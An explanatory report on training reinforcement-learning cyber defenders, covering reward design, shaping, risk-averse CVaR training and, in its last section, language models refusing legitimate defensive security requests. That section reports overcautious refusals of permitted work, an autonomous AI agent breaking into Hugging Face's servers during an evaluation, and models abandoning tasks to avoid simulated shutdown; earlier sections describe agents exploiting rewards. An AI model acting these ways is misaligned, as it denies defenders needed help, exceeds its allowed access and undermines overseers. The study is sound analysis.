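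The sign of the rewards doesn't explain the rest of the difference between sparse positive rewards and dense penalties. Bates and colleagues subtracted 1 from every sparse positive reward, so that a clean network scored 0 and any compromise scored −1. On a 10-machine network, the agents did about as well as before. A dense scheme that gave 1 point for each clean machine did about as badly as the dense penalties. Shifting every reward by the same amount leaves the best policy unchanged in these fixed-length episodes, but it can disrupt training. Larger shifts at first hurt performance because the standard PPO software limits two kinds of update together. Separating them largely solved the problem.

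Sparse rewards did not always do better than dense ones. In Yawning Titan with DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, the plain dense scheme averaged 0.77 compromised machines when the defender moved first, against 1.25 and 2.12 for the two sparse schemes. These results don't quite support the report by Bates and colleagues that one of the sparse schemes also won in every Yawning Titan setting with DQN.

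Training was also unreliable in the hardest setting. With 50 machines and a random order of moves, agents trained with the sparse positive-negative reward averaged 18 compromised machines, but the best of the 25 runs averaged only 0.94. An owner who trained only one agent and deployed it would be taking a large risk.

### Why a reward for disaster alone fades

The sparse negative scheme penalises an agent only when the attacker holds every machine, the outcome an owner fears most. It failed partly because it gives every other outcome the same score. In Yawning Titan, an agent scores 0 whether the attacker holds 49 of 50 machines or none. When the attacker moved first, sparse negative agents achieved an average return of 0.0, the best possible, with an average of 9.3 machines compromised.

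The second problem gets worse as the agent improves. Suppose that early in training, the agent suffers a disaster in one episode out of two, so a thousand episodes give it about 500 examples to learn from. Once disasters happen in one episode out of a thousand, the same amount of training gives it about one example. The agent then has almost no evidence about which of its actions affect whether a disaster happens.

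A defender receives a reward for a clean network more often as it improves. An untrained agent also finds this reward quickly, because each episode begins with the network clean or nearly clean. Bates and colleagues warn that agents may not find the reward so easily in other tasks. For example, a defender that takes over a network attackers already control might never reach the clean state and so never learn to value it.

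### Whether sparse rewards really lower the risk

Bates and colleagues conclude that their sparse rewards give better defence with less risk. The Yawning Titan results support this, since the sparse schemes' worst 5% of results were much better than the dense schemes' averages. In MiniCAGE, the more realistic test, the claim fails on the paper's own measure. Agents trained with sparse positive rewards had slightly fewer compromised machines on average than those trained with the standard rewards (1.29 against 1.41), but more in the worst 5% of results (3.11 against 2.02). The pattern was the same with DQN (2.97 against 2.32).

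They also allowed more of the attacks that matter most. The attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the standard rewards. Adding a penalty for these disruptions did not help, as agents trained with the sparse positive-negative reward allowed 2.56 per episode.

| Average per 100-step episode in MiniCAGE | Sparse positive | Standard CAGE 2 rewards |
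|---|---|---|
| Impacts on the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Privileged access to the operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Privileged access to enterprise servers | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Privileged access to users' machines | 20.64 | 4.20 |
| Restores of users' machines | 62.93 | 16.31 |
| Restores of enterprise servers | 3.01 | 57.36 |

Bates and colleagues still prefer the sparse positive agents because they kept the attacker mostly on users' machines, which have the fewest privileges. The standard agents repeatedly let it reach the enterprise servers and fought it there. Bates and colleagues write that this may be the best way to protect the operational server regardless of other losses, but that it keeps an attacker "stuck" near its target and seems untenable on a real network. They also suggest that the bad results may come from too little exploration in training, which better settings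 could fix.

The agents' restores match the earlier calculation. Under the standard rewards, clearing a user's machine rarely makes up for the 1-point penalty, but clearing a server usually does, so the agents mostly restored servers. They still made about 86 restores per episode, compared with 66 for the sparse positive agents. The penalty affected which machines they restored more than how often they restored them. An owner who looked only at the total would miss that they were holding back on users' machines.

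Which agent is better depends on how bad an impact is. Suppose a takeover of any server counts as 1 point of harm and a takeover of a user's machine counts as 0.1. Per episode, the sparse positive agent allows about 28.3 fewer points of harm on servers, 1.6 more on users' machines, and 0.25 more impacts. It is better on average unless one impact is worse than about 107 server takeovers. That could easily be true in a factory where a stoppage can injure someone, but is less likely in an office whose servers hold customer records.

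The takeover counts may, however, make the sparse positive agents look better than they are. Under the standard CAGE 2 rewards, these agents averaged −1.37 per step, against −0.99 for the standard agents, although their median was better (−0.97 against −1.09). A few very bad results must be pulling the average down. Bates and colleagues blame impacts, but 0.28 impacts per episode account for only 0.028 of the 1.37 points lost per step. Restores account for another 0.66. Unless the counts come from different runs, most of the remaining 0.68 must come from attackers who held machines for a long time, which takeover counts don't measure.

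Bates and colleagues also say that sparse rewards lead agents to use disruptive actions sparingly, even without a penalty for them. This was true in MiniCAGE but not always in Yawning Titan, where both successful sparse schemes produced agents that restored a machine on every step when the attacker moved first. The score Bates and colleagues used doesn't measure the resulting disruption. Even 66 restores in 100 steps would make a 13-machine network hard to use, so an owner still needs to penalise restores or firmly limit them.

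### Speeding up learning without changing the goal

Intermediate rewards can shorten training, but an agent may pursue them instead of the goal. If it gets a bonus each time it removes an attacker from a machine and no penalty when the attacker returns, it can increase its total reward by letting the attacker back in and removing it again.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for states that look closer to success. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

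$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the usual discount factor. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, proved that this addition never changes which policy is best. Any other kind of added reward may change it, unless the designer knows more about the task.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why by adding up the extra rewards over an episode of $N$ steps. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends:

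$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent can't change its starting state $s_0$, so the last term affects every policy equally. It may be able to influence the final state $s_N$, so the designer has to set the potential there to zero.

Without that condition, shaping can change the goal. In Grześ's example, an agent can finish in a state worth 0 points or one worth 100. If a designer gives the 0-point state a potential of 1,000, the 100-point state 10 and the starting state 0, the agent gets $1000\gamma$ for finishing in the 0-point state and $100 + 10\gamma$ for finishing in the 100-point state. It prefers the 0-point state whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1.

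If the potential is not zero when an episode ends, it can change how much a defender that can be lost is rewarded for surviving. Suppose a designer assigns a potential of −5 to any state in which the defender's own machine is under attack, and the episode ends when the attacker disables it. If the final potential stays at −5, the agent loses up to 5 extra points by being disabled and has more reason to hold back. If the final potential is zero, the extra rewards cancel. The final potential also needs to be zero in exercises that stop after a fixed number of steps, if the software counts no value beyond the last step.

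Shaping therefore can't make a risky defence optimal if it wasn't already. In the CAGE 2 example, clearing a user's machine for two steps lost 0.8 points. Suppose the designer gives a clean machine a potential of 5 and a compromised one a potential of 0. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains 5 points when it restores the machine and loses 5 when the attacker returns, so restoring still loses 0.8. To make restoring worthwhile, the designer has to change the underlying reward, either by cutting the penalty for restoring below 0.2 or by raising the penalty for a compromised user's machine above 0.5 per step. Müller and Kudenko (2025) make the same point about reaching a goal in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If the original reward doesn't favour the goal over other endings, shaping can't make it do so.

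Shaping can still make a real agent act more, because training often ends before the agent finds the best policy. An agent may ignore the restore action because it has never discovered how much restoring helps, and shaping can lead it to discover this. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. In effect, the designer gives the agent a better first guess, which experience can later correct.

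Even a perfect potential can fail if the agent's starting value estimates are wrong. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true long-term value of each square as its potential. When the starting estimates were all 1 or all −1, the agent hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked quickly but left some instability, which starting at 0.01 removed. They propose shifting the potential of every non-final state by a constant, which has a similar effect to changing the starting estimates and is easier to do with a neural network. However, the shift can make all endings look too good or too bad early in training.

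A defender also sees only part of its network, so it can't always tell what state the network is in. Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can build a suitable potential under those conditions.

In *Improving Resilience Against Cyber-attacks via Reward-Shaped Reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta (2026) of the US Naval Research Laboratory regularly fed each machine's importance and the current state of compromise into the reward. Dasgupta reports that this significantly shortened training and improved the defence on several simulated company networks. The result doesn't contradict the case for sparse rewards, since an added reward can speed up learning whether or not it changes what the agent finally learns. Anyone who copies the method should check whether the added term is a difference in potentials. If it isn't, the weight on important machines may teach the agent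 to abandon the unimportant ones, as the standard CAGE 2 rewards did.

### Rewards written by a language model

Designers can also ask a language model to write the rewards. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since overtaken (*Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, 2025). Their simulated network had 15 machines, and the defender could only place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. The experts' original rewards deducted 20 points for a decoy and nothing for inaction. The researchers gave these rewards to the model and asked for a more proactive defender.

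| Action | Experts' rewards | Model's first version | Model's second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Place a decoy | −20 | +20 | −5 |
| Remove a decoy | −1 | −10 | −10 |

The model's versions also included smaller recurring rewards and penalties. The second version came from a refined request to keep some penalty for decoys.

The researchers measured how many steps the attacker took to make its first impact against each defender. They reported the number of steps it exceeded in 95% of episodes. Against the standard attacker, this number was 15 with the experts' rewards and 11 with either version of the model's rewards. Against the "stealthy" attacker, it was 18 with the model's second version and 13 with both the first version and the experts' rewards. Against the "aggressive" attacker, it was 15 with the second version, 12 with the first and 10 with the experts'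 rewards.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest switching between defenders to suit the attacker. But their three attackers all followed the same script and differed only in how many points the defender lost for each of the attacker's moves, so a defender on a live network could not tell them apart. The results are better understood as a comparison of nine reward schemes against one attacker. Each scheme was tested for only 50 episodes, so the 95% figure depends on the worst two or three episodes.

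The first version rewarded the agent for placing decoys, whether or not they stopped anyone. Against the standard attacker, its agent placed far more decoys than the other two agents, but it delayed the impact no longer than the second version's agent and less than the agent from the experts' version. Rewarding a defender for acting can make it more active without improving the defence. A language model can easily draft many reward schemes, but the designer still has to check each one against results defined independently of the reward.

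### Setting and auditing the rewards

These studies suggest a procedure for an owner and an engineer who are building a network defender:

1. Before choosing any rewards, write down how much harm an hour of access to each kind of machine would do, and compare it with the harm from an impact and from restoring a machine that people are using.
2. Start with a reward for the state the owner wants, such as a clean network, and confirm that an untrained agent reaches it often. If the agent can be disabled in training, account for the value of the rewards it would lose, as for the patrol boat.
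3. For each defensive action that carries a charge, calculate how long it must keep the attacker out to repay the charge. Compare that with how fast attackers return. Wherever waiting wins and the owner would want action, change the charge or the penalty for the intrusion.
4. If training is too slow, add shaping in the potential-based form, with a potential of zero wherever an episode ends.
5. Train many agents from scratch and vary who moves first. Compare them on compromised machines, time under attacker control, impacts and restores, both on average and in the worst 5% of results.
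6. Retrain with the action charges set to zero. If the new agents defend machines that the old ones abandoned, the charges were making the old ones hold back.

The third step takes an afternoon and would have exposed the problem with users' machines in CAGE 2 before anyone trained an agent. The fifth step takes a lot of computing time. Bates and colleagues used about 1,478 processor-days, including preliminary experiments and repeats, on simulators much simpler than a company's network.

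The results may not carry over to a real network. Real attackers don't take turns, and they change their methods when a defence works. In Yawning Titan, randomising the order of moves alone raised the average number of compromised machines for the sparse positive-negative agents from 0.90, when the attacker always moved first, to 4.50. CAGE Challenge 4, a later competition with several defending agents, is still a simulation, though it addresses some of Claypoole and colleagues' concerns about realism.

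The score that exposed the weaknesses of dense rewards also depends on the simulator's record of every intrusion, including those that last less than a step. Owners of real networks have no such record. Their logs will usually lack any intrusion that the defender misses, so a defender that ignores users' machines could look excellent for months. To detect this neglect, an owner would have to stage intrusions on those machines and see whether the defender clears them.

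## Choosing how strongly the defender avoids rare heavy losses

Engineers usually train a defender for the best average return, but a defender with a good average can still suffer occasional heavy losses. They can instead train it to do well in its worst episodes. This can make heavy losses rarer, but it can also make the defender reluctant to act. Bates and colleagues measured the worst 5% of results only after training, and called training defenders to improve such results a promising direction for cyber defence.

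### Training on the worst episodes

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for conditional value at risk (CVaR), the worst-case average that Bates and colleagues used:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid R \le q_\alpha(R)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the return, $\alpha$ is the chosen fraction of worst returns, and $q_\alpha(R)$ is the cutoff below which they lie. CVaR is the average return over the worst 5% of episodes when $\alpha = 0.05$, and over all episodes when $\alpha = 1$.

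The standard training method runs a batch of episodes, ranks them by return and trains the policy only on the worst. Greenberg and colleagues used batches of 400, so training on the worst 5% uses only 20 episodes. Training makes the actions in those episodes less likely, and the change is larger the further an episode's return falls below the cutoff.

Suppose that holding back always yields −10 points. Defending yields +30 with probability 0.9 and −60 with probability 0.1, which averages 21. If $\alpha$ is at least 0.1, the worst cases include all the heavy losses, and successes make up the rest:

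$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{0.1 \times (-60) + (\alpha - 0.1) \times 30}{\alpha} = 30 - \frac{9}{\alpha}$$

| Worst fraction counted | Defending | Holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the average) | 21 | −10 | Defend |
| 50% | 12 | −10 | Defend |
| 22.5% | −10 | −10 | Equal |
| 15% | −30 | −10 | Hold back |
| 10% | −60 | −10 | Hold back |

### The fraction is a decision about when to defend

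An engineer who sets $\alpha$ to 0.1 instead of 0.3 decides that this defender will not defend. The owner should make that decision, and it is easier to judge when expressed as a limit on the chance of a heavy loss. If that chance is $q$, defending is better only when $\alpha$ is above $2.25\,q$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the defender therefore holds back whenever $q$ exceeds about 2.2%. A defender trained for the best average would accept a chance of up to 44%.

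When $\alpha$ is no larger than $q$, the value of success does not affect the score for defending. Judged by its worst 10% of outcomes, defending scores −60 whether a success earns 30 points or 3,000. If the defender is holding back, the owner therefore can't change its choice by raising the reward for saving the ship.

The meaning of the fraction also depends on what counts as one case. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, give the example of a patient who will have a knee replaced only once or twice, and so cares about the range of results from a single operation. For an owner who faces 100 attacks a year, by contrast, always defending earns about 1,600 points even in the worst 10% of years if the outcomes are independent, while always holding back loses 1,000. An owner who is strongly averse to a bad year can therefore still choose to defend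 every time. This no longer holds if one flaw lets an attacker defeat every copy of the defender, because the heavy losses then happen together.

The effect of training on the worst 5% of episodes also depends on how many episodes are quiet. If attacks come on one night in 20, and every attack is worse than a quiet night, the worst 5% of nights are the attacks, so the defender is trained for the best average result during attacks. If engineers simulate only attacks, the same setting trains it on the worst 5% of attacks, which makes it far more cautious.

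Engineers also write the setting in two opposite ways. In *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026), which uses CVaR to keep simulated vehicles from colliding, 0.1 is close to risk-neutral and 0.9 is strongly risk-averse. Under the definition above, the scale is reversed. In those simulations, greater risk aversion made the vehicles safer but used more energy. Even at the paper's 0.1 setting, 97.6% of vehicles survived among 15 moving obstacles and 92.2% among 35.

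### When training never finds the safer defence

A risk-averse defender may hold back because holding back scores best on its objective, as in the table, or because training failed to find a better strategy. Engineers can check by writing a simple defender by hand and scoring it on the same objective. If it scores higher than the trained one, training missed a better strategy. If nothing they try scores higher than holding back, the owner has to reconsider the fraction or the rewards.

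Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the training failure in a simulated maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard demands a payment. The payment varies and averages 32 points. The long path avoids the guard.

The guard deducts an average of only 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points per crossing, so the short path has the best average return. In the worst 5% of crossings, however, the deduction averages about 76 points, which leaves the agent below −60. An agent that never reaches the target or the guard scores −32, and one that arrives by the long path scores at least −16. At the 5% setting, the long path is therefore best, reaching neither is second and the short path is worst. A patrol boat may face a similar choice between blocking a craft from a safe angle, staying clear and ramming it.

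With ordinary training, the agent learned to take the short path. With standard CVaR training, it should have learned to take the long one but didn't. At times it took the long path in up to half of its training episodes, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%, so training never used them to update the policy. Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success*.

The agent couldn't learn much from its failures either. In most rounds of training, all the worst episodes scored exactly −32, so the cutoff was also −32. Each episode's influence depends on its distance below the cutoff, which was zero, and the policy stopped changing. Suppose that a share $\beta$ of episodes have the same lowest score, and that $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of escaping within $n$ updates, with $N$ episodes in each batch, is at most

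$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.25$ and batches of 400, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. In the maze, $\beta$ reached 0.9.

The remedy has two parts. Training starts with the average over all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst 5% over the first 80% of the run, so the agent learns from its successes early. Meanwhile, the simulator generates more episodes with a guard and with higher payments, so that the short path looks dangerous from the start. The software corrects for the altered odds when it updates the policy.

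Both parts were necessary. With gradual narrowing alone, the agent took the short path because it saw too few guards while it was still learning from averages. Harder conditions alone did not reduce the agent's blindness. Starting from an ordinarily trained agent also favoured the short path, and larger batches didn't expose the policy to the long one. The full remedy requires a simulator whose dangers engineers can adjust, which most developers of defenders have.

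The same problem can produce a defender that works but is too cautious. In a driving task, the agent had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it. The agent trained with standard CVaR stayed too far back and did worse than an ordinarily trained agent, even on the worst 1% of episodes. The agent trained with the combined method avoided the rare accidents and cut worst-case losses by 28%. In a web server task, the standard CVaR agent always kept eight servers on, while the combined-method agent kept five on and added more when demand surged.

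Later methods change how training uses the good episodes. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps them but limits how much a high return can count. All six of its runs in one version of the guarded maze found the long path, though the result was very sensitive to the cap. The cap has to be above the score for doing nothing, or no success could score better than inaction. In a similar maze, *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) found that standard CVaR training still failed and that return capping did not find the safe path in every run. Its own method, which also raises the cutoff, settled on that path quickly.

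### Exploring optimistically

Risk aversion can also stop an agent from trying the safer strategy often enough to learn its value. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) showed this in a modified guarded maze. The agent received a reward and a separate safety cost, and its average safety cost in the worst 5% of episodes had to stay below 5. The long path always had a safety cost of 4, while the short path had a safety cost of 2 without a guard and 20 with one.

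With a guard present 15% of the time, the short path has an average cost of 4.7, which is within the limit, but its cost far exceeds the limit in the worst cases. An agent that considered only averages always took this path. The existing risk-averse method often took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long path and so explored too little to correct the mistake.

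The modified agent trains several estimators of reward and cost. Where the estimators disagree, the agent has little experience, so it explores as though the reward were at the high end of their estimates and the cost at the low end. Cost counts for less in this choice while the estimated cost is below the limit. This optimism affects only which actions the agent tries in training, and the policy it finally deploys is still risk-averse.

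| Chance of a guard | Existing method found the long path | Optimistic method found it |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% of runs | 100% of runs |
| 10% | 30% of runs | 80% of runs |

Each setting had only ten runs. McCarthy and colleagues also had to add a small bonus partway along the long path, because agents got stuck in a corner in early tests. The gains were smaller in other tasks. In a simulation of preparing a building for random power cuts, the optimistic agent earned somewhat more reward at almost the same worst-case cost. In a harder navigation task, both methods exceeded the stricter of two cost limits.

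Keramati and colleagues used a related idea earlier. Their agent shifts some probability from the worst outcomes to the best possible one, and shifts more for actions it has rarely tried. They intended this for outcomes that are undesirable but not catastrophic. McCarthy and colleagues likewise don't guarantee safety during training. A defender should therefore explore this way only in simulation, where no real boats are at risk.

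After deployment, too little evidence can make a risk-averse agent reckless. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) tested a simulated car that planned its route from a fixed set of records. A shortcut crossed three hazardous squares and ended in a crash about 27% of the time. If the squares are equally dangerous, each causes a crash about 10% of the time, so five records of one square will show no crash in 59% of cases. An agent that estimates the crash risk directly from those records will put it at zero, and CVaR can't penalise a loss with an estimated probability of zero. In the experiment, the ordinary CVaR agent was unsafe while it had few records of the hazard, but a version that planned for the worst of a range of plausible crash rates stayed safe throughout.

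### Whose losses count

CVaR can favour defending or holding back depending on which losses the designer includes. In the earlier patrol-boat example, the ship is worth 100 points and the boat 20. Blocking a hostile craft cuts the ship's chance of being lost from 0.5 to 0.2, but raises the boat's from 0.1 to 0.6. Suppose that the two losses are independent:

| Losses counted | Worst 40%: block | Worst 40%: stay clear | Worst 10%: block | Worst 10%: stay clear |
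|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship only | −50 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Boat only | −20 | −5 | −20 | −20 |
| Both | −66 | −102.5 | −120 | −110 |

When the defender focuses on the worst 40% of outcomes, aversion to losing the ship favours blocking, while aversion to losing the boat favours staying clear. Counting both losses favours blocking because the ship is worth more.

When only the worst 10% of outcomes are considered, counting only one of the losses makes defending and staying clear equally good. Counting both favours staying clear, even though the ship is worth five times as much as the boat, because in the worst cases the ship is lost whatever the boat does and only the boat can be saved. An owner who sets a small fraction to protect the ship could therefore get a boat that abandons it. With these numbers, the better choice changes from staying clear to defending when the fraction rises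 above about 22%.

The designer should calculate such a table before training, using the losses of the whole organisation. A score that covers only the defender's own survival, or only the penalties for its actions, omits the losses that the defender is mainly there to prevent.

### A test on network defenders

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) reports one of the few attempts to train network defenders with CVaR. Five agents defended a simulated company network in CAGE Challenge 4 for 500 steps. Silva trained one version on only the worst tenth of episodes in each batch. This version did worse than a comparable ordinary version in the worst 10% of episodes, with a return of −6,509 compared with −6,226. It also had more catastrophic episodes, in which alerts passed a set level: 9% of its episodes, compared with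 1.5% for the ordinary version.

This is weak evidence against CVaR. Silva trained each version once, the ordinary version for 200 episodes and the CVaR version for 100. Silva suggests that such a short run doesn't contain enough variety for the method to work. Small batches add to the problem, because the worst tenth of a small batch may be a single episode.

Silva's main experiment limited the harm the defenders themselves could do. In each episode, they could restore at most 50 machines, with further limits on firewall changes and on restoring machines without evidence of an attack.

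| Defender | Average return | Worst 10% | Restores per episode | Episodes over the restore limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0 | 0% |
| Trained on reward alone | −3,979 | −5,864 | 355 | 100% |
| Trained with the limits | −6,992 | −9,694 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| Full system, with limits and a CVaR term | −8,144 | −11,074 | 48 | 13.8% |

Silva argues that nobody could deploy a defender that breaks the limit every time. That is fair, but both defenders subject to the limit protected the network less well than doing nothing, on average and in the worst cases. Doing nothing also never broke the restore limit and had no catastrophic episodes. A limit on disruption therefore needs to be paired with a minimum standard of protection, because otherwise a defender that never acts will look safest.

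The full system doesn't show what CVaR would add to such limits, because Silva's formula subtracts the CVaR term. As written, the formula gives the worst episodes slightly less influence on training, when it should give them more.

### When a mistake is irreversible

Risk aversion is most justified when one mistake can cause damage that no later success makes up for. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that already has a policy suited to familiar situations. In each round, it either follows that policy or abstains. Abstaining always yields 0, while following the policy yields at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the possible loss grows as situations become less familiar.

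If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round, whatever it faces, can provably have an infinite expected loss. Many learning methods begin this way, by trying every action once. The equivalent for a network agent would be opening an unfamiliar file while holding administrator rights over the whole company.

Liaw and Plaut also prove that there is a limit to what caution can achieve. Suppose that all of an agent's situations are very unfamiliar, and that acting is either always worth 1 point or always disastrous. The agent can find out which only by acting, and acting even once risks the disaster. But an agent that never acts may give up a point in every round, so no method does well in both cases. When some situations are familiar, their method acts only in situations close to those and stops wherever the evidence already shows harm. Its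 guarantee weakens rapidly as the number of inputs grows, so it would mean little for an agent in CAGE 2, which observes 52 values at every step.

The argument depends on holding back being safe, and for a defender it often isn't. In the first example of this section, holding back lost exactly 10 points. Suppose instead that it loses nothing 80% of the time and loses the 100-point ship 20% of the time. Holding back then averages −20, and its worst 10% of cases average −100, compared with −60 for defending. Defending is now better at every fraction of worst cases, and the most risk-averse owner has the most reason to insist on it.

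A designer can apply strong risk aversion to only some losses, for example by separating reward from cost as McCarthy and colleagues do. The cost could cover only irreversible harm, such as the compromise of an agent with wide access or a collision that kills someone. The ordinary average could cover recoverable losses, such as a sunk boat that the owner can replace or a deleted agent that the owner can restore from a copy. If an undefended attack would also cause irreversible harm, that harm belongs in the cost too, because otherwise the limit on cost will favour holding back.

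The right degree of caution can also change during a mission, for instance when only one boat is left. Some methods learn the whole distribution of returns, so an operator can change the fraction without retraining. But most of them train with a single risk setting, or with one that stays fixed during each episode. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) found that a standard agent of this kind consistently collided or left its permitted area under the risk settings tested, while an agent designed to adapt succeeded under most of them. An owner who plans to adjust a defender's caution in the field therefore has to train and test it with those adjustments.

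## Reducing refusals of legitimate defensive work

A defender built on a language model may also fail by refusing part of the job. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading models through commercial services. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the intruders were OpenAI agents acting on their own during a cybersecurity evaluation.

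### How training against misuse affects defenders

Developers train models to refuse requests that would help an attacker. Many also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. An analyst who asks how a piece of malware survives a restart uses the same words as a criminal who wants to write such malware. A refusal is therefore a learned response to the request. No study of these refusals shows a model refusing in order to protect itself, though there are reports of models abandoning other tasks to avoid simulated death.

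Some of these refusals are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards, it added a classifier that blocks harmless requests even more often during routine coding.

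A provider can have good reason to do this. Let $p$ be the chance that a request comes from an attacker, $A$ the harm from helping an attacker, and $D$ the harm from refusing a defender. Refusing does less harm on average when

$$p\,A > (1-p)\,D, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{D}{A+D}$$

If $A$ is 1,000 points and $D$ is 10, the provider should refuse whenever $p$ is above about 1%, even though nearly all the requests just above that threshold come from honest users. During a breach, $D$ might be 500, which raises the threshold to 33%. But the provider usually can't tell how urgent a request is, and the customer suffers most of the harm from a refusal.

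### What the 2024 models refused

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US event in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

| Requests | Refused |
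|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to break into) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With a security-sensitive word | 30.5% |
| Without one | 11.2% |
| With a sign of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |

These rates are probably too high. Software searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't help" or "could be misused for" and counted any match as a refusal, so it could count an answer that helped fully but included a warning. When three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, they found refusals in 35%, compared with the software's 50%. Campbell and colleagues also treat every request as legitimate defence, although one student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network.

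The zero for log analysis is misleading too, because the software put each request in the first category that matched and checked log analysis last. A request to search logs for malware therefore counted as malware analysis. Hugging Face's experience shows that providers do block log analysis when the logs contain enough attack material.

The security-sensitive words were eleven terms such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Requests that contained one were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. Campbell and colleagues call the requests without these words semantically equivalent, but they didn't compare matched pairs, and a request that mentions an exploit may be riskier. The published rates imply that only about 5% of requests contained any of these words, so nearly nine in ten refusals were of requests that contained none.

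Refusals seem to depend more on the overall meaning of a request than on the listed words or signs of authorisation. Campbell and colleagues trained one program to predict refusals from the whole text and another from only those words and signs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.83 and the second 0.57.

Students who indicated that they were authorised, for example by mentioning the "blue team" (the defending side), were refused more often. The refusal rate reached 50% when a request also contained a sensitive word, though the published figures imply that there were only about ten such requests. When the researchers rewrote refused requests without the sign of authorisation, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, because a model may answer a refused request on a second try, and the researchers do not report resubmitting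 the original wording for comparison. They suggest that models have learned to treat claims of authorisation as suspicious because attackers often make them falsely. Some suspicion is reasonable, since anyone can claim to be authorised.

### Refusals by current models

Results from 2026 show fewer refusals for investigation but often more for work that involves an exploit. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) gave models the logs from two simulated attacks and asked them to work out what had happened. No model refused in more than 5 of 93 attempts. However, Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 attempts at a set of hacking puzzles.

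Saebo and colleagues tested ten models in November 2026 on 430 pieces of vulnerable software. For each piece, they asked every model to find and explain a flaw, demonstrate a flaw, and turn it into a working attack. Defenders need demonstrations to check that a flaw is real and that a patch has fixed it. Security experts rated 157 of the demonstrations as low-risk because an attacker would still have much work to do.

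Five of the seven closed models (those available only through their developers' services) refused every request for a demonstration or an attack. They also refused between 28% and 62% of the requests that the researchers considered safe. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the most, including nearly half of the 430 requests just to find and explain a flaw. GPT-6 Astra refused only five of those. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the low-risk demonstrations but only 76% of the riskier ones, whereas a sensible policy would refuse the riskier ones more often.

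The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, refused at most 10 of 1,290 requests. They completed 59–64% of the risky tasks for which the researchers could check success. The line between safe and risky is uncertain, because pairs of experts disagreed about whether the same demonstration was safe or risky about 18% of the time.

Providers' filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, so most of these decisions are made outside the model the owner is instructing. Stating a role didn't reliably reduce refusals of safe requests. On a smaller set of 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 helped with 53% of safe requests when the user gave no context, and with 37–51% when the user claimed to be a student, a company's security engineer, a penetration tester (someone hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses) or a benchmark researcher.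 Stating a role instead made GPT-5.6 Terra more willing to help with risky requests.

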